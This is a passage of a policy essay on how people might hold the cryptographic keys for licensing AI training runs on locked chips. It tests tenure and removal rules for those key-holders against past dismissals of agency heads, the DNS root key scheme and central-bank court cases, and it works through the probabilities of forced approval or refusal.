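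Some of the components exist. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory and can prove to another computer that it is running approved software. Intel has sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. But these systems serve manufacturers and their customers, and none gives an independent official a say over what a chip does.

The legislation closest to passing deals with the location of chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The US Chip Security Act would require exporters to check that chips had not been diverted, using methods such as inspections or signals from the chip. In November 2026 Congress was considering it for the annual defence bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,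 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that they could carry it out. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill's deadlines as too long and its inspections as too predictable. Even a strict version would let regulators locate a chip but not decide what it could run.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. A flat ban leaves less to an official's judgement than a licence does, but someone must still decide whether a disputed run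 exceeded the limit.

### The argument, premise by premise

The cases of Bustani, Boutros-Ghali and the others suggest the following argument about key-holders:

1. A key-holder's decision will sometimes cost a powerful state dearly.
2. That state can reach the holder through the appointing body.
3. Replacing the holder transfers control of the key.
4. A court's remedy comes too late.

If all four premises are true, a powerful state can sometimes get the signature it wants by changing who signs.

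The first premise is well supported. ElBaradei angered Washington by reporting what his inspectors had found in Iraq, although the report could not prevent the invasion. A key-holder, by contrast, could stop a project on which a government had spent billions by refusing to license it.

But the holders might have very little to decide if governments agreed on a size limit for computations and the chips enforced it automatically, since no individual would have to refuse anyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this possibility and explains why it would probably not be enough. A chip can measure a computation but not how people will use the result, so some cases would still need human judgement. The rules would also have to change as AI changed. Automatic rules would reduce the number of disputes, but the remaining ones would be about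 the rules themselves, and the pressure would fall on the people who signed rule changes.

The second premise is true of some appointing bodies but not others. A powerful state can remove a key-holder or block their reappointment only if the voting rule and the other members allow it. In the agency cases, these conditions allowed the United States to have Bustani removed from the OPCW, but not to block ElBaradei's reappointment at the IAEA.

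More basically, the key holders may not be independent. *International Security Applications* expects the signing power to belong to "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. A government can tell its own representative how to sign, and replacing one who disobeyed would be an internal matter, so we can learn little about that arrangement from the ten cases. The cases are relevant if the shares are held by a body that is supposed to be independent, such as an international agency or a panel of outside experts. Sastry and colleagues mention independent auditors and an international body as possible holders. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA. If its director general held a key, that person would be in much the same position as ElBaradei.

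The third premise was true of every agency head who lost office. Bustani's signature, for example, mattered only because governments and staff recognized him as director-general. A chip would check a signature mathematically, regardless of what the appointing body had decided about the signer.

Suppose five of nine holders must sign, and the appointing body dismisses four who oppose a powerful state. If the dismissed holders keep their shares, their successors cannot sign. The remaining five could issue new shares to the successors, since holders can replace all the shares without changing the key. But if those five were willing to do this for the state, they could already have signed what it wanted, so the state would have gained nothing from the dismissals.

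If the shares stayed in the agency's safe instead, the successors could use them the same day, so the third premise depends on whether the design lets holders keep their shares. Letting them do so has a serious drawback, because a holder who took bribes would also keep a share, and the other holders would have to issue new ones to make it useless. Holders who die or disappear also take their shares with them, and if five of the nine did so, nobody could sign.

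Even when control passes to a successor, the successor may not obey the dominant state. Russia had voted to keep Bustani but welcomed his successor, Pfirter, and the United States did not choose Annan alone. But a state that wants a particular signature can ask candidates about it before supporting them.

The fourth premise rests mainly on Bustani's case, in which the ruling came almost fifteen months after his dismissal. A developer could finish a large training run in that time, and a judgment could not undo what the developer had learned from it. A court could act faster if its rules let it suspend a dismissal while it considered the case.

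The premise also depends on whether the state wants an approval or a refusal. Dismissing holders without replacing them cannot produce an approval, because approval needs working signatures, but it can stop the chips. With five of nine holders gone and their shares out of use, the remaining four could not renew a licence. A state that wanted a refusal could therefore remove key-holders without having successors ready, as the United States did with Bustani, and get the refusal at once.

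### Nine holders

The main defence against pressure is to have many holders. Suppose there are nine, any five can together approve a training run, and all nine would refuse a certain run without pressure. A powerful state presses each of them to approve it, and each gives way with probability 0.2, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly *j* of them give way is C(9, *j*) × 0.2^*j* × 0.8^(9 − *j*), where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from nine. Adding this for *j* from 5 to 9 gives the chance that the run is approved, which is 0.0196, or about 2 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single holder.

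If one vote can replace all nine holders, the state's chance of success is its chance of winning that vote, and raising the threshold from five to nine would not change it. A state with a 30 percent chance of winning would do better against nine holders who can be replaced together than against one who cannot be replaced.

The state could also replace holders one at a time. The next table shows the state's chance of getting five signatures if every successor obeys it and each remaining original holder still gives way with probability 0.2.

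| Holders replaced | Chance of five signatures |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 100% |

These figures assume that the dismissals do not frighten the remaining holders. If the first dismissal doubled the other eight holders' chance of giving way to 0.4, the state's chance of success after replacing one person would be 41 percent instead of 6. Nine holders who share an employer, a legal system and a fear of the same government are not independent safeguards.

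Raising the threshold *k* also makes an approval harder to force but a refusal easier. A state needs *k* holders to give way to force an approval, and *n* − *k* + 1 to force a refusal, because that leaves too few to sign. The chances below are for nine holders who each give way with probability 0.2.

| Signatures needed | Forced approval | Forced refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 87% | Almost 0 |
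| 3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 | Almost 0 | 87% |

Requiring all nine signatures protects strongly against a reckless training run, but it lets anyone who can frighten one holder shut down the chips. That risk might be acceptable for experimental systems, but it would be dangerous if hospitals and power grids depended on the same chips. A threshold of five is a sensible default when allowing a reckless run and wrongly shutting down the chips would be equally bad, but this is rarely the case.

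*International Security Applications* proposes two thresholds to deal with this. All the approvers would have to sign a change to the rules, but a smaller number, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules for another period. One state could then block a new rule without being able to switch everything off. The proposal works less well with very few approvers, since any two out of three could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. The report also suggests letting chips fall back on a basic set of permitted uses when a licence expires. This would make a forced refusal less damaging, but the report describes it as technically very difficult.

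### The internet's root keys

A group of volunteers already shares control of the cryptographic key for the root zone, the list at the top of the domain name system. This system translates internet names into numerical addresses. Since 2010, computers have been able to use such a key to check the root zone's contents and detect forged answers. PTI, an affiliate of ICANN, manages the key under a contract with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, according to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

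IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the volunteers. Fourteen officers, seven for each of two sites, help operate the key at signing ceremonies. Seven others hold shares that would help restore it from a backup, and twelve more are in reserve. A ceremony needs at least three of the site's seven officers, and a recovery needs five of the seven shareholders. Five officers would therefore have to refuse to block a ceremony at one site, but only three shareholders would have to refuse to block a recovery.

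Candidates apply for vacancies by sending a statement of interest. Nobody closely connected with the organizations that run the system (ICANN, PTI and Verisign, which maintains the root zone) may serve, but the rule does not mention governments. The 21 officers and shareholders come from 17 countries, and three officers or shareholders are American.

The 21 representatives also serve for a long time. Four have served since 2010, and the median service of the 19 who have left is 12 years, longer than that of UN secretaries-general. But ICANN appoints them all. It named eight new representatives in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025). Each officer holds a metal key to a box inside the site, and the smart card that activates the equipment stays in that box. If ICANN replaced the officers, their successors could take over the cards, so premise three is largely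 true here.

Replacing the cryptographic key is much harder than replacing the people, because every computer that checks the root zone's signatures has to update its own copy of the public key. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), the key had been replaced only once by March 2023, after eight years. A public key built into a chip's circuits would be even harder to replace, so a government that wanted control of the existing chips would have a strong reason to target the holders.

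The root-zone arrangement shows that a threshold scheme can run for sixteen years with volunteers from many countries. It is much weaker evidence that such a scheme can withstand a determined government, because the officers do not decide what goes into the root zone. PTI checks changes requested by the operators of domains such as .org, and the officers help sign the keys that protect the result. No state risks losing a war or a major industry if the officers do their job properly. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* also gives the public the scripts, logs and photographs of each ceremony, so an unexplained change would be hard to hide. AI developers and governments would probably not allow their training runs to be this open.

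### Higher stakes and control of the chips

The United States worked hard to remove Bustani, who headed only a small agency. Governments may come to believe that their security depends on advanced AI, and would then press key-holders much harder. In the example of nine holders, doubling each holder's chance of giving way from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of a forced approval from 2 percent to 27 percent. A threshold scheme greatly reduces the risk of forced approval when each holder is likely to resist, but it loses most of that value as holders become more frightened.

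Higher stakes would also give other governments more reason to resist. Britain refused to help remove ElBaradei, and a government that feared a rival's training run would have a stronger reason to defend the people who could stop it. It is unclear which effect would be larger. The pressure might also take forms absent from the ten cases, which mostly involved votes, money and reputations. A government that thought its survival was at stake might threaten the holders or their families, and secure appointments would do little to protect them from that.

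Finally, a state that makes its own chips may not need a key-holder's permission for long. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a state could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the locks. It would keep its factories and could eventually do what the holders had forbidden, whereas the United States gave up its vote when it left UNESCO and gained no power over the agency's work.

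But leaving would take time. According to *International Security Applications*, no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, so other states would have a chance to react. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could restrain countries outside an agreement. If one powerful state dominated that coalition, it could put the same pressure on the key-holders' defenders.

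A state that cannot make advanced chips would depend most on the holders' approval, but it might have little influence over their appointment. The greatest danger of removal comes from a state that has strong influence over appointments and would need years to replace the locked chips. For such a state, a campaign to remove a holder who refused to sign, like the three-month campaign against Bustani, would be much faster than replacing the chips.

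## Tenure rules for key-holders, tested on the three cases

If a powerful state can remove a key-holder faster than it can replace its chips, the scheme needs rules that make removal harder or less useful. Courts, central banks and international agencies already use most such rules. The cases of Bustani, Boutros-Ghali and ElBaradei are only a rough test of these rules, because each agency had a single head and governments might have campaigned differently under different rules. The examples below again assume nine independent holders, any five of whom can sign.

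### A single term

Limiting officials to a single term prevents governments from blocking their reappointment, and it probably makes them freer while they serve, as it did for judges at the European Court of Human Rights. It would have spared Boutros-Ghali the 1996 veto but would not have helped Bustani, who was removed during his last permitted term.

Under the rule, ElBaradei would have left office without the United States having to ask anyone for a vote. His first term began at the end of 1997, so a single seven-year term would have ended in late 2004, and even an eight-year term in 2005.

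The drawback is that honest but mediocre officials are harder to drop. Zahran and colleagues recommended up to two five-year terms and formal performance appraisals by a committee of member states. Opponents told them that it would be hard to agree on who should judge an elected official and by what criteria. A committee could avoid part of this problem by checking only whether key-holders read the applications, answered on time and guarded their shares properly. But a poor appraisal would have little effect, because key-holders could not be reappointed anyway.

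### Appointments spread over time and between bodies

The seven members of the US Federal Reserve Board serve staggered 14-year terms, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. One term therefore ends every two years, and a president who filled only those seats would need at least six years after the first appointment to make the fourth and reach a majority.

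Nine key-holders on staggered nine-year terms would produce one vacancy a year. Even if a powerful state won every appointment and every successor obeyed it, the state would be certain of forcing an approval only after the fifth appointment. If all nine terms ended on the same day, one successful campaign would be enough. But staggering is useless if the appointing body can dismiss all nine holders at once. It would not have helped any of the three agency heads, since a single post cannot be staggered. It also means an appointment contest every year, each of which could end in deadlock.

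Different bodies could also appoint different holders. Suppose three bodies choose three holders each and can dismiss only their own. A powerful state has a 30 percent chance of winning over each body, independently of the others, and can then replace that body's holders with obedient ones. Each holder who isn't replaced has a 20 percent chance of giving way, as before.

| Appointing bodies | Signatures needed | Forced approval | Forced refusal |
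| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5 | 31% | 31% |
| Three | 5 | 37% | 37% |
| One | 7 | 30% | 48% |
| Three | 7 | 13% | 75% |

With a threshold of five, splitting the appointments slightly raises the chance of a forced approval. The state has three chances to capture a body, and if it captures one, it needs only two of the other six holders. With a threshold of seven, the split cuts the chance of a forced approval by more than half, but any one captured body can then block every licence. The bodies may not be independent, because the same governments could sit on all of them.

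Each of the three agencies had a single head, but at two of them a second body affected the outcome or could have. Bustani would have stayed if dismissal had required the consent of both the OPCW's Council and its Conference, because the Council had already rejected the motion against him. Boutros-Ghali needed the approval of both the Security Council and the General Assembly for a second term, and the Security Council blocked it. Requiring two bodies to agree therefore protects an official from dismissal but makes reappointment harder.

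### Counting every member

A rule requiring two-thirds of all members, or 97 votes, for removal would have saved Bustani. Even if all 43 abstaining states had supported the motion to remove him, it would have fallen six votes short.

This rule could also protect a corrupt agency head. Dismissal would have required 97 votes, and only 98 states took part. If Bustani had been caught taking bribes, two friendly governments could have kept him in office by abstaining. A fairer rule would not count the 30 states that had lost their votes over unpaid dues. The motion would then have needed 77 votes, and the United States would have had to win over 29 of the 43 abstaining states. That is still a high barrier, but governments could clear it with good evidence.

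The rule of counting all members, including those that abstain, should apply only to dismissal. If the IAEA's Board had counted all 35 members when deciding on ElBaradei's reappointment, the United States could have blocked him by persuading 11 other governments to abstain. No method of counting would have helped Boutros-Ghali while the veto remained.

### Listed causes and fair hearings

A treaty can limit dismissal to named causes, such as serious misconduct or incapacity. The Conference dismissed Bustani for a lack of confidence, which would not have fitted such a list. But the Americans had about thirty complaints and could have presented his overspending as neglect of duty. The members also dismissed him after the OPCW's own legal adviser had told them it would be unlawful. A list without a court to enforce it would probably have strengthened his later claim for compensation without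 keeping him in office. It would not have helped Boutros-Ghali or ElBaradei, because governments need no cause to refuse a further term.

A list of causes also gives a hostile government a reason to search for one, as American officials did in the transcripts of ElBaradei's telephone calls. The wording matters too. The law on removing Federal Reserve governors does not define "cause". In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038, "for cause", over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She denies the allegations.

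According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the government argued that "cause" covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and that no court could review the president's judgement. Cook argued that it covered only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for her 5–4. It found the government's definition too lenient and hers too strict but did not offer its own, so ten months after the attempted dismissal it was still unclear exactly what a president could fire a governor for.

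The Court was clearer about procedure. A president must tell a governor the charges and allow a reply, perhaps only in writing, before a removal takes effect. Courts can also keep the governor in office while they hear the case. The government had argued that any remedy, probably back pay, should come only after the litigation, which is roughly what happened to Bustani. The majority thought such a delay would seriously interfere with the Fed's independence.

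In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and scheduled a hearing at the White House (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*, 2026). Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", and in November she refused to appear because she considered the outcome predetermined (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). Whether or not the allegations are true, a hearing offers little protection if the person seeking the removal chooses who conducts it.

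Zahran and colleagues proposed that either an agency's internal oversight or ethics office or their own Joint Inspection Unit investigate accusations against the agency's head and report directly to the member states. The Unit is the better choice because an internal office normally works for the person under investigation. But member states would still make the final decision, and one of them might have brought the accusation.

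An American key-holder might have no such protection. On the day of the Cook ruling, the Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress could not shield the heads of most independent federal agencies from dismissal at will. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reads the decision as covering principal officers at executive agencies throughout the government. The majority exempted the Fed because it saw the Fed as following in the tradition of the country's early national banks. An office that licenses AI chips would have trouble finding a similar precedent. An international body outside the US government would avoid this problem.

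### A central banker whom a court restored

The strongest rule against dismissal would delay any dismissal until an independent court approved it. Bustani would have kept his post under this rule, since the judges who eventually heard his case found his dismissal unlawful. But he would have had to run the OPCW for about a year while its largest contributor wanted him gone and might have withheld its dues. The rule would not have helped Boutros-Ghali or ElBaradei, because nobody tried to remove them during a term.

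The Court of Justice of the European Union has restored an official in this way, though only after he had lost his powers. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of seeking and accepting a bribe in 2013 to help a private bank. It released him on 19 February but barred him from acting as governor and from leaving the country without permission. He could therefore no longer take his seat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area.

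The ECB's statute allows a government to relieve a national governor of office only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. Both the governor and the Governing Council can challenge the decision directly at the Court of Justice. Rimšēvičs did so in March, and the ECB followed three weeks later.

Latvia argued that it had only suspended the governor, since only its parliament could dismiss him, and that his equally independent deputy could take his place. The judges disagreed. *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (Smits, 2020) reports that, in their view, even a temporary ban could put pressure on a governor, and a government could escape review by imposing one after another. Latvian law allowed this ban to last 22 months, possibly until his term ended.

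The Court accepted that a government might need to suspend a governor during a criminal investigation, but required "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct. Latvia provided no such evidence, either with its written arguments or in the documents it produced after the hearing (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank*, 2019). The Court annulled the suspension on 26 February 2019. Rimšēvičs went back to voting in the Governing Council and served until his term ended that December.

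The main difference between Rimšēvičs, who got his post back, and Bustani, who did not, was that Latvia had not appointed a new governor, whereas the OPCW had appointed Rogelio Pfirter. Rimšēvičs also wanted to return, and Bustani did not ask to. Speed does not explain the different outcomes, since both courts took about a year from the official's complaint to the judgment.

The judges' powers also mattered. Advocate General Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, thought it could only declare that Latvia had broken the rules, leaving Latvia to lift the ban. The Court annulled the ban itself, so the governor's return did not depend on a further decision by the authorities that had suspended him. Smits also values the ECB's right to sue, because it means the bank's independence does not depend on one governor's willingness to sue. Brazil and Mexico had no such right over Bustani's removal.

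In July 2018, while the case was pending, the Court's vice-president issued an interim order requiring Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate to sit on the Governing Council. He treated a governor's long absence as serious and irreparable damage to the ECB, partly because the Council needs a quorum. Latvia kept its seat, but the authorities that had suspended Rimšēvičs did not choose who filled it.

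Latvia is a small state with much to lose from defying EU law, and it was pursuing a suspected crime, not punishing a decision it disliked. The case is therefore weak evidence that a court could make the United States or China accept the return of a key-holder.

### Cancelling and reissuing a share

Replacing a key-holder means making the old share useless and issuing a new one. In the simplest scheme, the key is the height at which a line crosses an axis. The remaining holders choose a new line that crosses at the same height with a different slope, and give a point on it to everyone except the person removed. An old point and a new point together don't reveal the key, but two old points still do, so the remaining holders must also destroy their old shares.

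In the panel of nine, a reissue requires at least five people with valid shares. If the appointing body dismissed five holders at once and they kept their shares, the remaining four could not cancel those shares, and the chips would go on accepting signatures from five private citizens. This protects very well against a dominant state, but governments would have no technical remedy if the five were corrupt.

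The rules must also specify who may order a reissue. If the appointing body can order a reissue on the day of its vote, it can stop a bribed holder within hours, but a dominant state can replace an honest holder just as fast. If the remaining holders decide alone, they might protect a corrupt colleague or expel one who keeps disagreeing with them. A safer rule would require a court order, which the holders would have to carry out.

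Waiting for a court is less dangerous with a key-holder than with an agency head. A corrupt director-general can do a great deal of harm in a year, but a corrupt key-holder has only one of nine shares and cannot approve anything without four other holders.

If even this seems too risky, the other eight could reissue their shares at once and leave the accused holder's place empty until the ruling, with five signatures still required. This lowers the chance of a forced approval from 2 percent to 1 percent, but raises the chance of a forced refusal from 2 percent to 6 percent. The chance of a forced refusal would rise to 34 percent with three places empty and 67 percent with four, so the rules should allow only one such suspension at a time unless the court permits more.

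Filling the place before the ruling would also risk repeated changes of holder. In Trump v. Wilcox, the Supreme Court kept two other dismissed American officials out of office while they sued, partly to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements. With a key, every reversal would require another reissue, because a temporary successor might have copied the share. An alternate, like the one Rimšēvičs could name, would be better than a successor chosen by the accusers. But a corrupt holder might pick an accomplice, so each holder should name an alternate on taking office, when nobody yet knows which decisions will cause trouble and the appointing body can still object.

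### While a post is empty

If governments could not agree on successors and five of the nine places fell empty, nobody could sign a licence, just as the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body could not hear appeals after the United States had blocked new appointments. The scheme needs a default rule for this situation, but any such rule would give someone a reason to keep the places empty.

| Default during a vacancy | Who gains by blocking appointments |
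| --- | --- |
| Chips stop when their licences run out | A state that wants its rivals' chips to stop, or has unlocked chips of its own |
| Chips run without licences | A state or developer whose project the holders would have refused |
| Existing licences continue, but the holders issue no new ones | The state that already has the most licensed computing power |
| The outgoing holder stays until a successor arrives | A state that likes the outgoing holder |

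Stopping the chips is safest if the main fear is a reckless training run, but it would also interrupt essential services. Letting them run freely would remove control of them just when governments were fighting over it. Continuing existing licences is a reasonable compromise for ordinary work, although it would freeze any country's lead. A state in the lead might then block every nominee while objecting to their qualifications.

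Keeping the outgoing holder in place is the only default that might have changed the result for Boutros-Ghali. He would have remained secretary-general after 31 December 1996 until the Council agreed on someone else. The African states would have had less reason to put forward other names, and France could have kept him in office by vetoing every alternative. To replace him, the United States would have needed a successor everyone could accept instead of a single veto. ElBaradei would also have stayed, since Washington never found a rival candidate. The rule would not have helped Bustani, who was dismissed mid-term.

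Such a default is better for an official whom most governments support, but it would also let a state that had placed a loyal holder on the panel keep that person there indefinitely by rejecting every successor. Limiting the extension to six or twelve months, after which the alternate could take over, would reduce this danger.

Some vacancies are avoidable. Zahran and colleagues recommended that agencies choose a new head at least three months before the current one leaves, but this deadline only helps if some further step follows when governments miss it.

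### Holders who deserve to go

Rimšēvičs is also the best example for opponents of secure tenure, because the EU court put him back at the head of a central bank and two Latvian courts later found him guilty of bribery. The first convicted him in December 2023 and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to Central Banking's *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*. An appeal court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). He denies the charges, which included accepting a paid holiday in Kamchatka.

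The EU court applied the law correctly. It had to decide on the evidence that Latvia gave it, and Latvia could have kept him suspended by supplying enough. But evidence of corruption can take years to assemble, and here almost six years passed between the arrest and the conviction. Accusations against a key-holder might be harder to prove. A government could learn from an intercepted message that a holder had sold a signature, but be unable to prove it without exposing its source. A closed hearing would help, but the holder would struggle to answer evidence that only the judges could see.

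A holder can also be captured without breaking any law, perhaps by hoping for a job with an AI developer or by gradually adopting the industry's view of what is safe. Financial disclosure and a ban on such jobs for some years after leaving office would reduce the temptation. Zahran and colleagues found, however, that several UN organizations placed no restrictions on what their heads did after leaving.

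The hardest case is an honest holder who makes a bad decision, who might approve a dangerous training run or refuse one that would have produced valuable medicines. Allowing dismissal for bad decisions would remove the holder's protection, because a dominant state would call any decision it disliked a bad one. Members could instead be allowed to overturn a decision by a large majority, after a delay and with published reasons, while leaving the holder in office. A powerful state could campaign for that too, but it would have to win a separate vote on each decision, and holders would not have to fear for their posts.

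One can also object on democratic grounds that nine people whom nobody can vote out would have a say over a technology that affects almost everyone, while many of the governments they could refuse have won elections. Fixed terms and a power to overturn their decisions partly answer this objection, but do not make the holders representative. Supporters of such a scheme should admit that they are trading some democratic control for protection against a single government.

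| Rule | Protects against a dominant state? | Protects against a bad holder? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One non-renewable term | Yes, at renewal | Only by setting an end date |
| Staggered terms | Yes, if dismissal is also hard | Partly; one bad choice fills one seat |
| Listed causes without a court | A little | Yes, for misconduct |
| Two thirds of all members to dismiss | Yes | No; it makes dismissal harder |
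| Several appointing bodies | Against forced approvals, with a high threshold | Partly; one bad body cannot approve alone |
| Court approval before removal | Yes | Not until the ruling |
| Court approval, with suspension on evidence | Yes | Yes, for misconduct |
| Immediate reissue by the appointing body | No | Yes |

Allowing removal only for listed causes, enforced by an independent court, with a power to suspend holders on good evidence, comes closest to protecting against both dangers. Staggered terms limit the damage from either. Neither rule stops a government from blocking a holder's reappointment, so holders would also need to be limited to a single term. These rules together don't protect against honest error, so the power to overturn decisions also matters.

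All of this assumes that states join. A government with a large AI industry might refuse to let key-holders it could not dismiss control what its chips may run, especially if its armed forces used those chips. It could demand a veto over appointments or a right to recall key-holders, and other states might have to agree, because a scheme without the main chip-producing countries would control very little. A moderately independent panel that covers most advanced chips could be more useful than a fully independent one that covers few.

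The euro area shows that governments sometimes accept officials they can't freely dismiss. By 2019, 19 countries had agreed to the restrictions that Latvia ran into, and the EU checks that a country's central bank is independent enough before the country can adopt the euro. Each government still chooses its own governor, which makes the loss of control easier to accept. A key scheme could similarly let each major state appoint one holder but not recall them. States would probably choose loyal people, but none would appoint more than one of the nine. They might not accept even that, because they could fear that a key-holder's decision would give a rival a military advantage, which was not a concern with the ECB's interest rates.
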